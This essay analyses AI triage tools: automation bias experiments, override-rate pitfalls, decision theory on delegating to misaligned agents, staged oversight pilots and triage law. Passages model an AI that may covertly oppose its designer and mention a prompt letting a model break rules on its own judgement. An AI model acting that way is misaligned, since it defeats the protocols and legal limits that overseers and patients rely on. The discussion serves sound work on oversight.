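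*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The drop was smaller but still large among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

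Both experiments used cases where nobody could be hurt, and errors were probably more common than in a tool a hospital would buy. Doctors in clinics may be more careful. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's report were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who had none. This is good evidence that doctors didn't copy the reports wholesale, but it doesn't rule out automation bias, because a few doctors following rare bad advice would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

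### Measures that reduce the harm

Withholding doubtful predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments. They had all confirmed beforehand that the message about a withheld prediction expressed no opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions remaining on the screen distracted them. In triage, a nurse might similarly treat a blank recommendation as reassurance and assign a sick patient too low an urgency level.

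The benefit would probably be smaller in a hospital. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to hide, whereas a working system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. The paper also tests each arrangement against working without AI but doesn't test the two arrangements against each other, so the improvement from 50% to 55% is less certain than the drop from 62%.

Familiarity with AI may help. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, withholding the wrong predictions brought accuracy back to its original level, and the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points above its original level, compared with 13 points among those who had not. This is a reason to try supervised practice before a tool goes live, but doesn't show that practice would work. The experienced users were also more likely to be older, male and physicians, and the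 researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A wrong triage level may be more persuasive with a fluent explanation than without one. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that clinicians prefer plain-language summaries to technical charts, but the format they prefer won't necessarily protect them from wrong advice.

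In the pathology experiment, time pressure moved people's final judgements closer to the AI's recommendations. Nurses are therefore least likely to notice a triage tool's mistakes in a crowded emergency department, where the tool could help most. More experienced participants in the experiment relied on the AI less, which protects against bad advice but may also mean ignoring good advice.

### Why an override rate is not enough

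Hospitals can easily count how often staff override a tool, but the override rate doesn't show whether they override the right recommendations. The rate alone therefore can't establish automation bias when it is low or distrust when it is high. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as "trust calibration", which means matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

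Suppose three departments use a tool that recommends the right triage level for 900 of every 1,000 patients. Nurses in each department override it 100 times, and whenever they override a wrong level, they choose the right one.

| Department | Right levels overridden | Wrong levels overridden | Patients who end up at the right level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 960 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 900 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 820 |

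Nurses in departments A, B and C all override the AI triage tool 10% of the time. Department A's nurses make better decisions than the tool would alone, while department B's do no better than if they had always followed it. Department C's overrides are no more accurate than random ones, and its patients would be better off if the nurses never overrode the tool.

Nurses seem to differ in how well they judge when to override an AI triage tool. Taylor and colleagues found that nurses who often agreed with the tool generally outperformed it, while nurses who seldom agreed did worse than the tool alone. A nurse who agrees with a recommendation assigns the same level as the tool, so any difference in performance on the same patients must come from the overrides. Overrides were mostly improvements in the first group but not in the second. As the researchers acknowledge, the first group may have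 been better clinicians who knew when to disagree. Telling the second group to agree more often might raise their scores, but it wouldn't teach them to spot the tool's mistakes.

Building such a table requires knowing the right level for each patient, which is difficult because triage affects the patient's outcome. If a nurse moves a patient up to level 2 and prompt treatment keeps them out of intensive care, the records may make the override look unnecessary. Some overrides, like moving up the patient with the kidney stone, also reflect values, and no later test result can show whether they were right.

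Agreement with the tool is just as ambiguous. A nurse may accept level 3 because the tool recommended it or because they would have chosen it anyway. A hospital could distinguish the two by asking nurses to record a provisional level before seeing the recommendation, at least for a sample of patients. It would then know how often the advice changed a decision and whether it improved it.

A single rate can also hide changes over time. Nurses may start by checking every recommendation and later accept them out of habit, or learn which kinds of patient the tool gets wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. It proposes giving some people the tool throughout a trial, giving others no access, and switching it on or off for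 the rest at staggered times. Switching it off after months of use would also show whether nurses who had relied on the tool had become worse at triage without it, which matters to hospitals because computers can fail.

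## When handing over a triage decision is justified

The nurses using these hospital tools still make the final decision. Delegation removes that human check, so whoever hands a decision over has to judge beforehand whether the machine will do better than the person it replaces. Medics' willingness to delegate doesn't show that delegation is justified, since people can be willing to hand over decisions they ought to keep.

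*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026), published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), sets out a theory of when to hand over a decision. It starts from the fact that people already delegate to others whose priorities differ from their own. For example, patients rely on doctors because doctors know much more about medicine, even when those doctors spend less time on their case than they would like.

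### Values, accuracy and reach

In this theory, whether to delegate depends on how much the agent's values differ from those of the person delegating, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and which actions it can take (its reach). For example, a triage program might give more weight than a medic does to saving the most lives, estimate blood loss more accurately, and use a drone to examine casualties in a street the medic can't enter.

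One of the paper's examples shows how a difference in values can outweigh the benefit of better information. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she averages 2.00. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain. If his payoffs were the same as Alice's, letting him choose would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob's payoff is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability, so he opens some boxes she would want shut and leaves shut some she would want opened. Alice averages 1.92 when Bob chooses, so she should keep the decision.

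A program's reach affects which triage decisions come up at all. A program that sorts casualties slightly worse than a medic may still be worth using if its drones find ten people whom nobody else would reach for an hour. But a bad decision can do far more damage when the program controls every ambulance in a region than when it controls only one.

### Every decision, or one kind of decision

Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. It is rational only if the person, after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, would agree with its preference between any two options. If the agent ranks even one pair wrongly, the person might face a choice between just those two options, and would do better to make that choice alone.

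Suppose a machine applies the same triage priorities as a medic, except that it favours casualties from its own side. If the medic delegates every triage decision to it, that includes the choice between a comrade and a more badly wounded enemy fighter. The same medic could reasonably let it sort the casualties of a civilian train crash, where this difference would never affect a decision.

A narrow task can also make poor probabilities harmless. Herrmann and colleagues show this with bets on rain, and the same reasoning applies to internal bleeding. A machine might put the chance of bleeding at 60% for every casualty who is bleeding and 40% for every casualty who isn't, while a medic who can't tell them apart puts everyone at 50%. If surgery is worthwhile above some threshold between 40% and 60%, the machine selects only the casualties who are bleeding, and all of them. At any other threshold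 it makes the same choices as the medic, so the medic never does worse by delegating. But the machine's probabilities are far too close to 50%, and they would be dangerous in a program that had to weigh a bleed that is certain against a 70% chance of a fatal head injury.

To decide whether to hand over a bounded class of triage decisions, a person needs to compare the total harm they expect from the machine's errors with the total they expect from their own. They don't need to agree with the machine about everything.

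### A break-even calculation

Suppose a medic misjudges the facts in 20 of every 100 cases and a machine does so in 5. In another *d* cases, the machine has the facts right but chooses differently from the medic because its priorities differ. If all these errors are equally serious, delegation is better when 5 + *d* is less than 20, or *d* is below 15.

Errors rarely all cost the same. A value error may matter little if the medic found the two patients hard to separate, and a great deal if the machine leaves someone untreated for a reason the medic finds repugnant. Waiting for the medic can also do harm. If a value error costs *v* times as much as a factual one, and waiting does as much harm as *h* factual errors per 100 cases, delegation wins when

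5 + v × d < 20 + h, which means d < (15 + h) / v

The table gives the value that *d* must stay below:

| Cost of a value error | No harm from waiting | Waiting costs 10 errors | Waiting costs 40 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a factual error | 15 | 25 | 55 |
| Three times as much | 5 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| Five times as much | 3 | 5 | 11 |

When a doctor is in the next room, the harm from waiting, *h*, is close to zero, so a modest difference in priorities is enough to rule out delegation. For a medic with forty casualties, *h* may matter more than any other term in the formula.

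The calculation assumes that medics always follow their own priorities, but the kidney volunteers did not always follow theirs. If waiting does no harm and a value error is three times as bad as a factual one, the limit on *d* rises from 5 to 9 when the medic would go against their own priorities in 4 of the 100 cases.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows *d*. If a machine disagrees with a medic on 4 of 40 test cases, the best estimate of *d* is 10 in 100, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 24. The total also measures success by the medic's priorities, which the patients never agreed to. A favourable result shows that delegation serves those priorities, but it doesn't show that a health service should share them.

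### Limiting what a doubtful machine can do

A designer who can't tell how well an AI is aligned can still restrict it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares the designer's objective or opposes it. The designer knows how often a treatment helps each group of patients but not which individuals it will help. The designer can fix the share of each group that the AI may treat, which is easy to audit, and limit how informative the AI's data are.

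In an invented example of these limits, a treatment helps half of 600 patients and does equal harm to the other half, so treating everyone or no one gives a net benefit of zero. The designer lets the AI treat 100 patients and provides data that can identify some patients as certain to benefit but can't show that anyone has less than a 40% chance of benefiting. At best, all 100 benefit. At worst, the AI deliberately picks patients with a 40% chance, so 40 benefit and 60 are harmed, a net loss of 20.

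In another group of 600, the treatment helps only 30%, so the designer would treat nobody without the AI. If the floor is 20% instead of 40% and 75 people are treated, the AI can gain at most 75 and lose at most 45. A designer who counts possible losses three times as heavily as possible gains would use the AI in the first group but not the second.

Fudenberg and Liang show that, in general, a cautious designer delegates only in groups where treating and not treating are almost equally good choices, because extra information is most valuable there. A fixed share suits a clinic with a predictable patient list better than a bombing, where nobody knows in advance how many people will need a red tag. In this model, too, a treatment either helps or harms a patient, and everyone agrees on which it does.

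### Passing on the difficult cases

Selective delegation divides the work case by case. The machine decides the clear cases and passes uncertain or value-laden ones to a person. It should pass a case on when

expected cost of the machine's decision > expected cost of the person's decision + cost of waiting for the person

In this version of the earlier example, *d* is 16 and all errors cost the same:

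| | 60 clear cases | 40 difficult cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic's errors | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Machine's factual errors | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Machine's value errors | 2 | 14 | 16 |

The medic alone makes 20 errors and the machine alone makes 21. If the machine takes the clear cases and the medic takes the difficult ones, they make 13. Medical imaging offers some real evidence for this approach. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, cites CoDoC, a 2023 system that chose between an AI's reading and the usual clinical process. The paper reports that such a system can improve accuracy while reducing workload.

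The gain depends on recognising the difficult cases. The machine can use its own probabilities to identify factually uncertain cases, if those probabilities are accurate. Its confidence is a poor way to identify cases that depend on value judgements, since language models can be just as consistent on dilemmas that divide doctors as on cases where doctors agree.

A better test would be to repeat the decision with every set of priorities the hospital considers acceptable, and pass the case to a person if the answer changes. In the three-casualty example, operating on A is better when the weight *w* on the person in most danger is above 1.5. If the hospital accepts any weight from 1 to 2, the answer changes at 1.5, so a person should decide. If surgery would raise A's chance of survival to 75%, operating on A is better at every acceptable weight, and the machine can make the decision.

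Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, also advise caution, because a small change in the inputs can reverse the choice when the uncertainty in estimates and stated preferences is larger than the gap between two options. They favour rules that work across the plausible range of inputs, such as minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. That rule doesn't always produce an answer. With weights from 1 to 2, for example, the worst shortfall is 0.2 whether the team chooses A or chooses B and C.

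### When nobody is free

Difficult cases tend to arrive when staff are busiest. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems with a limited number of human experts, where the harm from passing them a case depends on how busy they are. In the table above, the medic makes 8 fewer errors than the machine on the 40 difficult cases, or 0.2 per case. Once waiting for the medic does more harm than 0.2 of an error per case, the machine should decide the difficult cases too, even though it gets 18 of the 40 wrong by the medic's standards.

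If a program hands over a case when nobody is available to take it, the patient keeps waiting. *MPD²-Router* matches cases to available experts, which does not help when there are none. The hospital therefore needs to choose a default beforehand. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) considers systems in which the fallback is automated. In triage, this might mean applying the ordinary protocol and drawing lots to break ties, with human review as soon as someone is available.

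Selective delegation can also leave mistakes undetected. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* gets human feedback only on the cases it passes on, so it isn't corrected when it keeps a case it should have passed on. Sending people a random sample of the supposedly clear cases would expose some of these errors, but it would add work for staff who are already short of time.

### Tests with checkable outcomes

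The best evidence for sharing work in this way comes from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the AI also marked suspicious areas.

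Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. AI produced no more false alarms and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Over two years of follow-up, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds with AI, compared with 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out AI increasing these cancers by more than 20%, the limit its researchers had set beforehand.

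This strongly supports letting a machine decide how much human attention each image gets, but it is weaker support for removing people, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

Utah is testing a more gradual handover. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a program from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments for adults. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the program issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. The program chooses only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. The pilot ends in October 2027.

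In another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, a program that renews psychiatric prescriptions must qualify for each reduction in doctors' oversight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which doctors review in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Regardless of its confidence in its own decision, the program must also pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, among other things.

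Staged review lets a regulator stop a pilot before much harm occurs. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend a third pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews common prescriptions. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). About three months into the pilot, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit.

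Small stages can miss rare harms, however. A program that makes no serious errors in 250 cases could still have a true serious-error rate of up to about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it makes none in 100 cases, the upper limit is about 3%.

### Why these methods only partly carry over

The Swedish method can check a triage program's predictions but not its priorities. A missed cancer eventually becomes apparent, and a doctor can usually tell whether a prescription renewal was safe. In the three-casualty example, follow-up would show who survived but not whether the team should have given A the hour.

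Utah's agreement thresholds have a different problem, which is that doctors disagree on contested cases. On a dilemma that splits doctors 18 to 7, a machine that always follows the majority will agree with a randomly chosen reviewer 72% of the time. A second randomly chosen doctor would agree with that reviewer only about 60% of the time. Both would fail a 98% test. Using a single commander as the reviewer doesn't solve this, because someone who reverses one contested choice in seven, as the kidney volunteers did, can't match their own choices 98% of the time. A program could pass only if its developers kept contested cases out of the test.

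Reviewers could instead ask whether a competent medic could defend each decision. This would catch a program that left the operating theatre empty, but not one that favoured the younger patient in every close call. Reviewers would also need to compare the overall pattern of decisions with a policy the hospital had chosen in advance.

Mass-casualty incidents are too rare to supply hundreds of reviewed cases, so most of the practice would have to be in simulations. The extended version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that the higher the stakes, the less people can learn by trial and error whether to delegate.

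### Acting alone after a mass-casualty incident

The strongest argument for unsupervised triage is that the alternative may be no triage. Suppose 40 casualties can neither walk nor wave, a single medic needs two minutes for each, and five of them will bleed to death within 20 minutes. If the medic treats them in no particular order, he or she reaches ten people in time, including on average 1.25 of the five. A program that identified four of the five from drone images would let the medic reach all four within eight minutes. Even if its priorities differed from the medic's in other respects, it would probably save lives.

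People who must choose among dying patients do so under great strain. *Critical care readiness in conflict and disaster-affected Somalia* argues that triage should rest on transparent protocols and institutional accountability rather than on individual clinicians under pressure. A machine can apply a protocol to the fortieth casualty exactly as it did to the first. But the paper's argument mainly supports setting priorities beforehand, which a hospital can do without a machine, and the paper also calls for multidisciplinary review.

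Some people object to machines making life-and-death decisions even when the results are good. *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* describes this concern in the debate over autonomous weapons, where an international panel asked whether such decisions should ever pass to machines, whatever the consequences. The objection is weaker in triage because the purpose is to save people, and waiting for a human decision does little for the dignity of someone who bleeds to death in the meantime. It is stronger when a machine decides that responders should stop trying to save someone.

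There are practical objections too. A program that misreads weak breathing in heavy rain may make the same mistake with every casualty at the scene, with nobody there to notice. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis technologies, cites experiments by van den Bosch and colleagues suggesting that people stay more engaged, and triage complies better with ethical requirements, when machines advise or take on delegated tasks than when machines triage autonomously.

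Some builders of triage robots have more modest aims than the In the Moment programme. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) calls for human oversight and for robots that aid experts rather than replace them. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), by a team in DARPA's separate Triage Challenge, takes the same position. This position doesn't help a casualty whom no expert can reach, so the practical question is which decisions a machine may make until one arrives.

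Letting an AI act alone is easiest to justify when it decides the order in which responders go to casualties. Moving one casualty up delays another, but a medic who arrives ten minutes later can change the order. An "expectant" tag is much harder to justify, because responders will then minimise treatment, and the person may die before anyone reassesses them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes a similar limit in an existing system, the Aerial Remote Triage System, which checks casualties from the air for major bleeding, walking, consciousness and signs of life, and has a separate violet category for people whom it would be unethical to classify as dead from a distance.

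## Which values a triage system may follow, and who answers for it

In the Moment's researchers can measure how strongly a medic favours casualties from their own unit, or gives lower priority to casualties who caused the situation. They can also steer a machine to show the same tendencies. But using either tendency to decide whom to treat first on a battlefield would break the law of war. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention (1949), which protects wounded and sick soldiers, "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment".

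### The Geneva rule

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention lets doctors at an overwhelmed aid station start with the wounded soldiers for whom delay would be fatal, whichever army they belong to. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook that medical reasons, but not nationality, can justify priority. The article also forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria, which can include disability. A 1977 protocol, ratified by Britain but not the United States, applies the same principle to wounded civilians.

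On a plain reading, the rule affects In the Moment's attributes very differently:

| Attribute | Can it set the order of treatment? |
|---|---|
| Affiliation focus | No, because a casualty's unit is not a medical reason |
| Merit focus | No, because blame is not a medical reason |
| Lives saved | Probably, because it depends on medical predictions |
| Quality of life | Doubtful, because marking a casualty down for a disability may be an adverse distinction |
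| Personal safety | Mostly outside the rule, because it concerns whether the medic can reach a casualty at all |
| Search or stay | Mostly outside the rule, unless the medic leaves someone for a non-medical reason |

The answer for lives saved is only "probably" because "urgent" can be read strictly. In the three-casualty example, A is in the most danger, so a strict reader might say A must come first. But armies have long treated the chance of survival as a medical reason too, which is how they justify the "expectant" category.

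Merit focus and affiliation focus were two of the four attributes in the study where medics chose the aligned machine 85% of the time. McVay and colleagues report only the overall figure, so it isn't clear how many medics would still have preferred a machine that matched them only on the other two. Measuring these forbidden tendencies can still be useful, for instance to show a medic in training how much they favour their own unit.

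The steering methods work equally well for lawful and unlawful targets. Hu and colleagues' high-fairness prompt instructs the model not to prioritise people by group membership, identity or prior actions, which is close to what Article 12 requires. Their prompt for low protocol focus allows the model to break a rule if it judges that the rule wasn't meant for the situation or would lead to a worse result. A model with that prompt and a high target for affiliation could justify breaking Article 12, so a military system needs some limits that its users can't change.

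Such limits can leave a system with no basis for choosing between patients. In the earlier example of two crash patients, the system compared them only on merit and affiliation. If it may use neither, someone must supply the medical facts. If those are equal, the system needs a neutral tie-breaker such as a lottery.

### The argument from military necessity

Some military writers would give commanders more freedom. Wiggins (2026) describes proposals that medics in large-scale combat first treat the soldiers who can return to duty soonest, a practice known as reverse triage. The rationale is that winning the war quickly is the best way to heal the most people. *Military Medical Ethics*, an older US military textbook, holds that military doctors must give absolute priority to military needs in cases of real necessity.

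Fitness to return to duty is not an urgent medical reason, so reverse triage seems to conflict with Article 12 even when all the casualties are from one army. The argument for it also depends on a prediction that is very hard to check. Leaving a dying soldier to wait so that two lightly wounded ones can fight again saves lives only if those two change the course of the battle.

Bobier and Hurst, in *Battlefield Triage*, consider favouring patients by nationality when supplies are short and no evacuation is coming. They call this a moral tragedy, meaning that no available choice is free of blame. That may be a reason to sympathise with a medic who saves a friend, but it doesn't help a designer choose an alignment target months earlier. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, recommends that commanders endorse clear ethical guidance before a conflict so that clinicians don't have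 to settle these dilemmas alone. Software makes such guidance more pressing, because somebody has to choose its priorities in advance.

### Checking a machine against its role

A triage system can comply with Article 12 and still make poor medical decisions, so Rauch and Molineaux propose checking its decisions against the standards of the job it has taken over. They start from role-based ethics, the view that an AI doing a professional's job must be at least as competent as the professionals who usually do it. For military triage, they take the standards from the Tactical Combat Casualty Care guidelines, which US forces use.

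Simply rejecting every departure from the guidelines would be too strict. Guidelines can't cover every situation, and the best treatment may be impossible when supplies run out or a helicopter can't land. Experienced medics then make choices that differ from the textbook but make sense in context. The framework allows for this by comparing the machine's decision with past decisions in similar situations. In outline, the check works like this:

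1. Find what the guidelines recommend in this situation.
2. Accept the machine's decision if it follows them.
3. If it doesn't, look for similar cases in which people made the same kind of exception.
4. Accept the exception if those cases justify it.

If the guidelines call for a tourniquet but the machine recommends packing the wound and pressing on it, the recommendation fails the second step. It could still pass the fourth if a medic in a stored case did the same after running out of tourniquets, and the current medic has run out too.

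A program could also cite past decisions to justify choices it shouldn't make. For example, the library might contain twenty cases in which medics treated a comrade before a more badly wounded enemy. The check must therefore limit what precedent can justify, perhaps allowing departures from clinical guidance but never from Article 12.

The check also doesn't settle the difficult decisions. A surgical team could defend operating on patient A or on patients B and C, so both choices would probably pass.

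### Whose values should count

The treating clinician could choose between such options. Clinicians see the patient, can notice things no rule covers, and have to live with the decision. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hessian doctors' chamber's journal, Hessisches Ärzteblatt, argues that no law can ever regulate triage, because each case needs its own medical and ethical judgement. The objection to leaving the choice to clinicians is that a patient's chances would depend on who is on duty. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), from Germany's national disability council, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, reports that disabled people fear discrimination when there is no protective rule. The editorial's argument also offers little support for a machine that copies a clinician, since a profile built from a few dozen of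 the clinician's old answers is a poor substitute for judgement if judgement is valuable because it responds to the individual case.

Patients have the strongest claim to decide their own treatment because they live with the results. McVay and colleagues suggest that their methods might one day help patient advocates by building a patient's lifestyle and treatment priorities into medical decisions. A patient who would refuse weeks on a ventilator shouldn't be among the candidates for one. But when two patients both want the last ventilator, a triage system can't choose between them based on their own values.

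A hospital can apply one policy to everybody, publish it and correct it when it goes wrong. But it also has its own interests. The triage tool in the three American emergency departments raised their estimated operating margin, and a hospital might choose priorities that move patients through quickly even when priorities that slow them down would be fairer.

The public has a good claim to a say in priorities because it pays for much of the care and anyone may need it. But surveys have found that majorities favour giving lower priority to a patient with a profound learning disability. The law can protect people who would lose such a vote, and it binds both doctors and hospitals. However, it is slow to change and too general to choose between A and the other two.

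The most defensible arrangement divides the decisions among the five. The law would rule out certain reasons for prioritizing patients, and the health service would publish a policy within those limits after consulting the public. Clinicians would judge the medical facts and could depart from the policy if they recorded why. Patients would decide whether they wanted the treatment.

This leaves a small role for an individual medic's profile. If a hospital accepts any weight *w* from 1 to 2 on the person in most danger, a surgeon's own preference could settle the choice between A and the other two. But patients with identical injuries might then get different treatment depending on the surgeon. The hospital could prevent this by fixing a single weight, and would need a good reason not to.

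### Emergency triage in EU law

The European Union's AI Act classes emergency patient triage as a high-risk use of AI. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, control data quality, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act doesn't cover systems that serve only military purposes, so it would not apply to a triage system built solely for army medics.

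The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* help show which systems count as high-risk. A program that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. So is a chatbot that judges how urgently someone in a mental health crisis needs help. A display that shows a commander casualties' locations and body temperatures is exempt because it only organises facts and doesn't evaluate them for triage. Software that schedules medical appointments falls outside this entry in the high-risk list, although Kohane's example of two patients competing for one free half-hour shows that scheduling can involve the same conflict of values.

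Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commission's draft guidelines are not binding. Under the draft, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a clinician reviews its output, because human oversight is already required of such systems. A triage tool that is also a medical device must comply with both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules.

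Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them:

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, including emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are high-risk because they are, or are safety parts of, regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
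| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | Steps to comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. The exception for older systems is a significant gap, because a private hospital could keep using a triage program from 2026 for years without the new duties applying, as long as nobody significantly changed its design.

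The amended Act may make discrimination easier to find. It allows developers and hospitals to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. But the Act doesn't specify whether a system should prioritize saving the most lives or treating the sickest first. A developer could meet its requirements with either priority, so labels that describe a program's values would still be useful.

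### Discrimination and device rules in the United States

In the US, rules against discrimination are the main legal limit on the reasons a triage system can use. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applied this to "patient care decision support tools", a category that includes both AI and paper flowcharts. As issued, the rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

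The care-management program that ranked Black patients too low didn't use race as an input, so checking its inputs for race would not have revealed the problem. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a program, but a hospital would have to compare the program's results across groups to notice the problem.

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act protects disabled people specifically. Another 2024 rule, as issued, forbids hospitals that receive federal money from limiting treatment because of stereotypes about a disability or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. A doctor may still withhold a treatment that would not work for a particular patient.

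The department's civil rights office had already intervened in crisis planning during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, Alabama agreed to drop old criteria that would have allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disabilities. Tennessee agreed that doctors might need to adjust a test of consciousness used in the SOFA score. Otherwise, a patient who could not speak before falling ill would lose points on the test for not answering questions, and would appear closer to death than they are.

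The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress has exempted certain programs that support clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the program. In guidance from 2022, the FDA reasoned that software for time-critical decisions fails this condition because the user may not have time for the review. The agency revised its guidance in January 2026, but only Congress can remove the condition. An algorithmic decision-maker that acts alone could not qualify for the exemption, because no clinician reviews its decision before it acts.

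Device regulation concerns whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use. That covers whether a program recognises internal bleeding, but not whether patient A should get the operating theatre.

### Germany's triage law and its fall

Germany went further than most countries by writing a triage criterion into national law, and then lost it. In December 2021, its Federal Constitutional Court held that the legislature had to protect disabled people when intensive care runs short. Parliament responded a year later with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes its main provisions, which applied only to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease:

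- Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival.
- They could not count disability, age or frailty against a patient.
- They could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.
- Two doctors experienced in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.

According to Alpmann Schmidt (2026), a German legal publisher, if the first two specialists disagreed, a third joined and the majority decided. The section also required that decisions be documented.

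Doctors challenged the law, and the court declared it void in an order dated 23 September 2025. The court found that the law interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it because the constitution leaves such rules to the states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether survival chances were the right criterion, so the ruling doesn't support the editorial's claim that no law can regulate triage.

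The duty to protect disabled people remains. The office of Bavaria's disability commissioner called on the states to pass uniform rules quickly (Behindertenbeauftragter Bayern, 2025). *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) complained that the court first faulted the legislature for failing to act, then found four years later that it had addressed the wrong legislature.

A triage program's legal limits need to depend on where and when it is running, and someone has to be responsible for updating them. Germany's Section 5c would have prohibited the reallocation of ventilators that Maryland's framework allows. After the ruling, each of the country's sixteen states could adopt a different rule.

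### Dividing responsibility

When a triage decision goes wrong, a sensible principle is that people should answer for what they could have changed. This can lead to different people depending on the fault:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The program misreads vital signs it was built to interpret | The developer |
| Staff use a program designed for adults on children | The hospital that allowed it |
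| The alarm threshold gives too little weight to missed cases | Whoever set or approved the threshold |
| The alignment target favours the medic's own unit | The commander who approved it, and the developer who made it possible |
| A nurse with time to act ignores clear signs that a patient is getting worse | The nurse |

The law doesn't always follow this principle, but some rules come close. Osborne Clarke notes that an organisation that changes the purpose of an AI tool may take on the developer's duties under the AI Act. A hospital could take on these duties if it turned a program for predicting admissions into one for rationing intensive care beds. New EU rules on product liability, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Under these rules, an injured patient can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the developer was negligent.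 But a program that works exactly as intended and follows priorities the patient rejects is much less clearly defective.

Under the law of war, commanders are themselves responsible for unlawful orders and for failing to prevent violations they knew about or should have known about. An alignment target that puts the commander's own unit first is in effect a standing order for every machine that uses it.

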